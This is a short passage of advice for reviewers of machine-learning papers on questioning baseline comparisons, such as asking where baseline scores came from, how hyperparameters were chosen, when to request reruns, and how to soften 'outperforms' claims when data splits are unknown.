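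Reviewers can ask for most of this with little extra work for the authors. The quickest question is where each baseline number came from. Reviewers can then ask how many settings the authors tried and which data they used to choose among them, and request the file of identifiers and predictions. Reviewers with wider concerns about a scientific study can ask for a completed checklist with the revised version, as Princeton University's *REFORMS* page suggests.

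A rerun is a bigger request, so reviewers should reserve it for baselines that take little compute or that the main claim depends on. It would be unfair to reject a paper because an earlier paper didn't report its split. But if the authors can neither find the split nor rerun the baseline, a reviewer can ask them to replace "outperforms" with "higher than the published score, split unknown" in both the abstract and the table.
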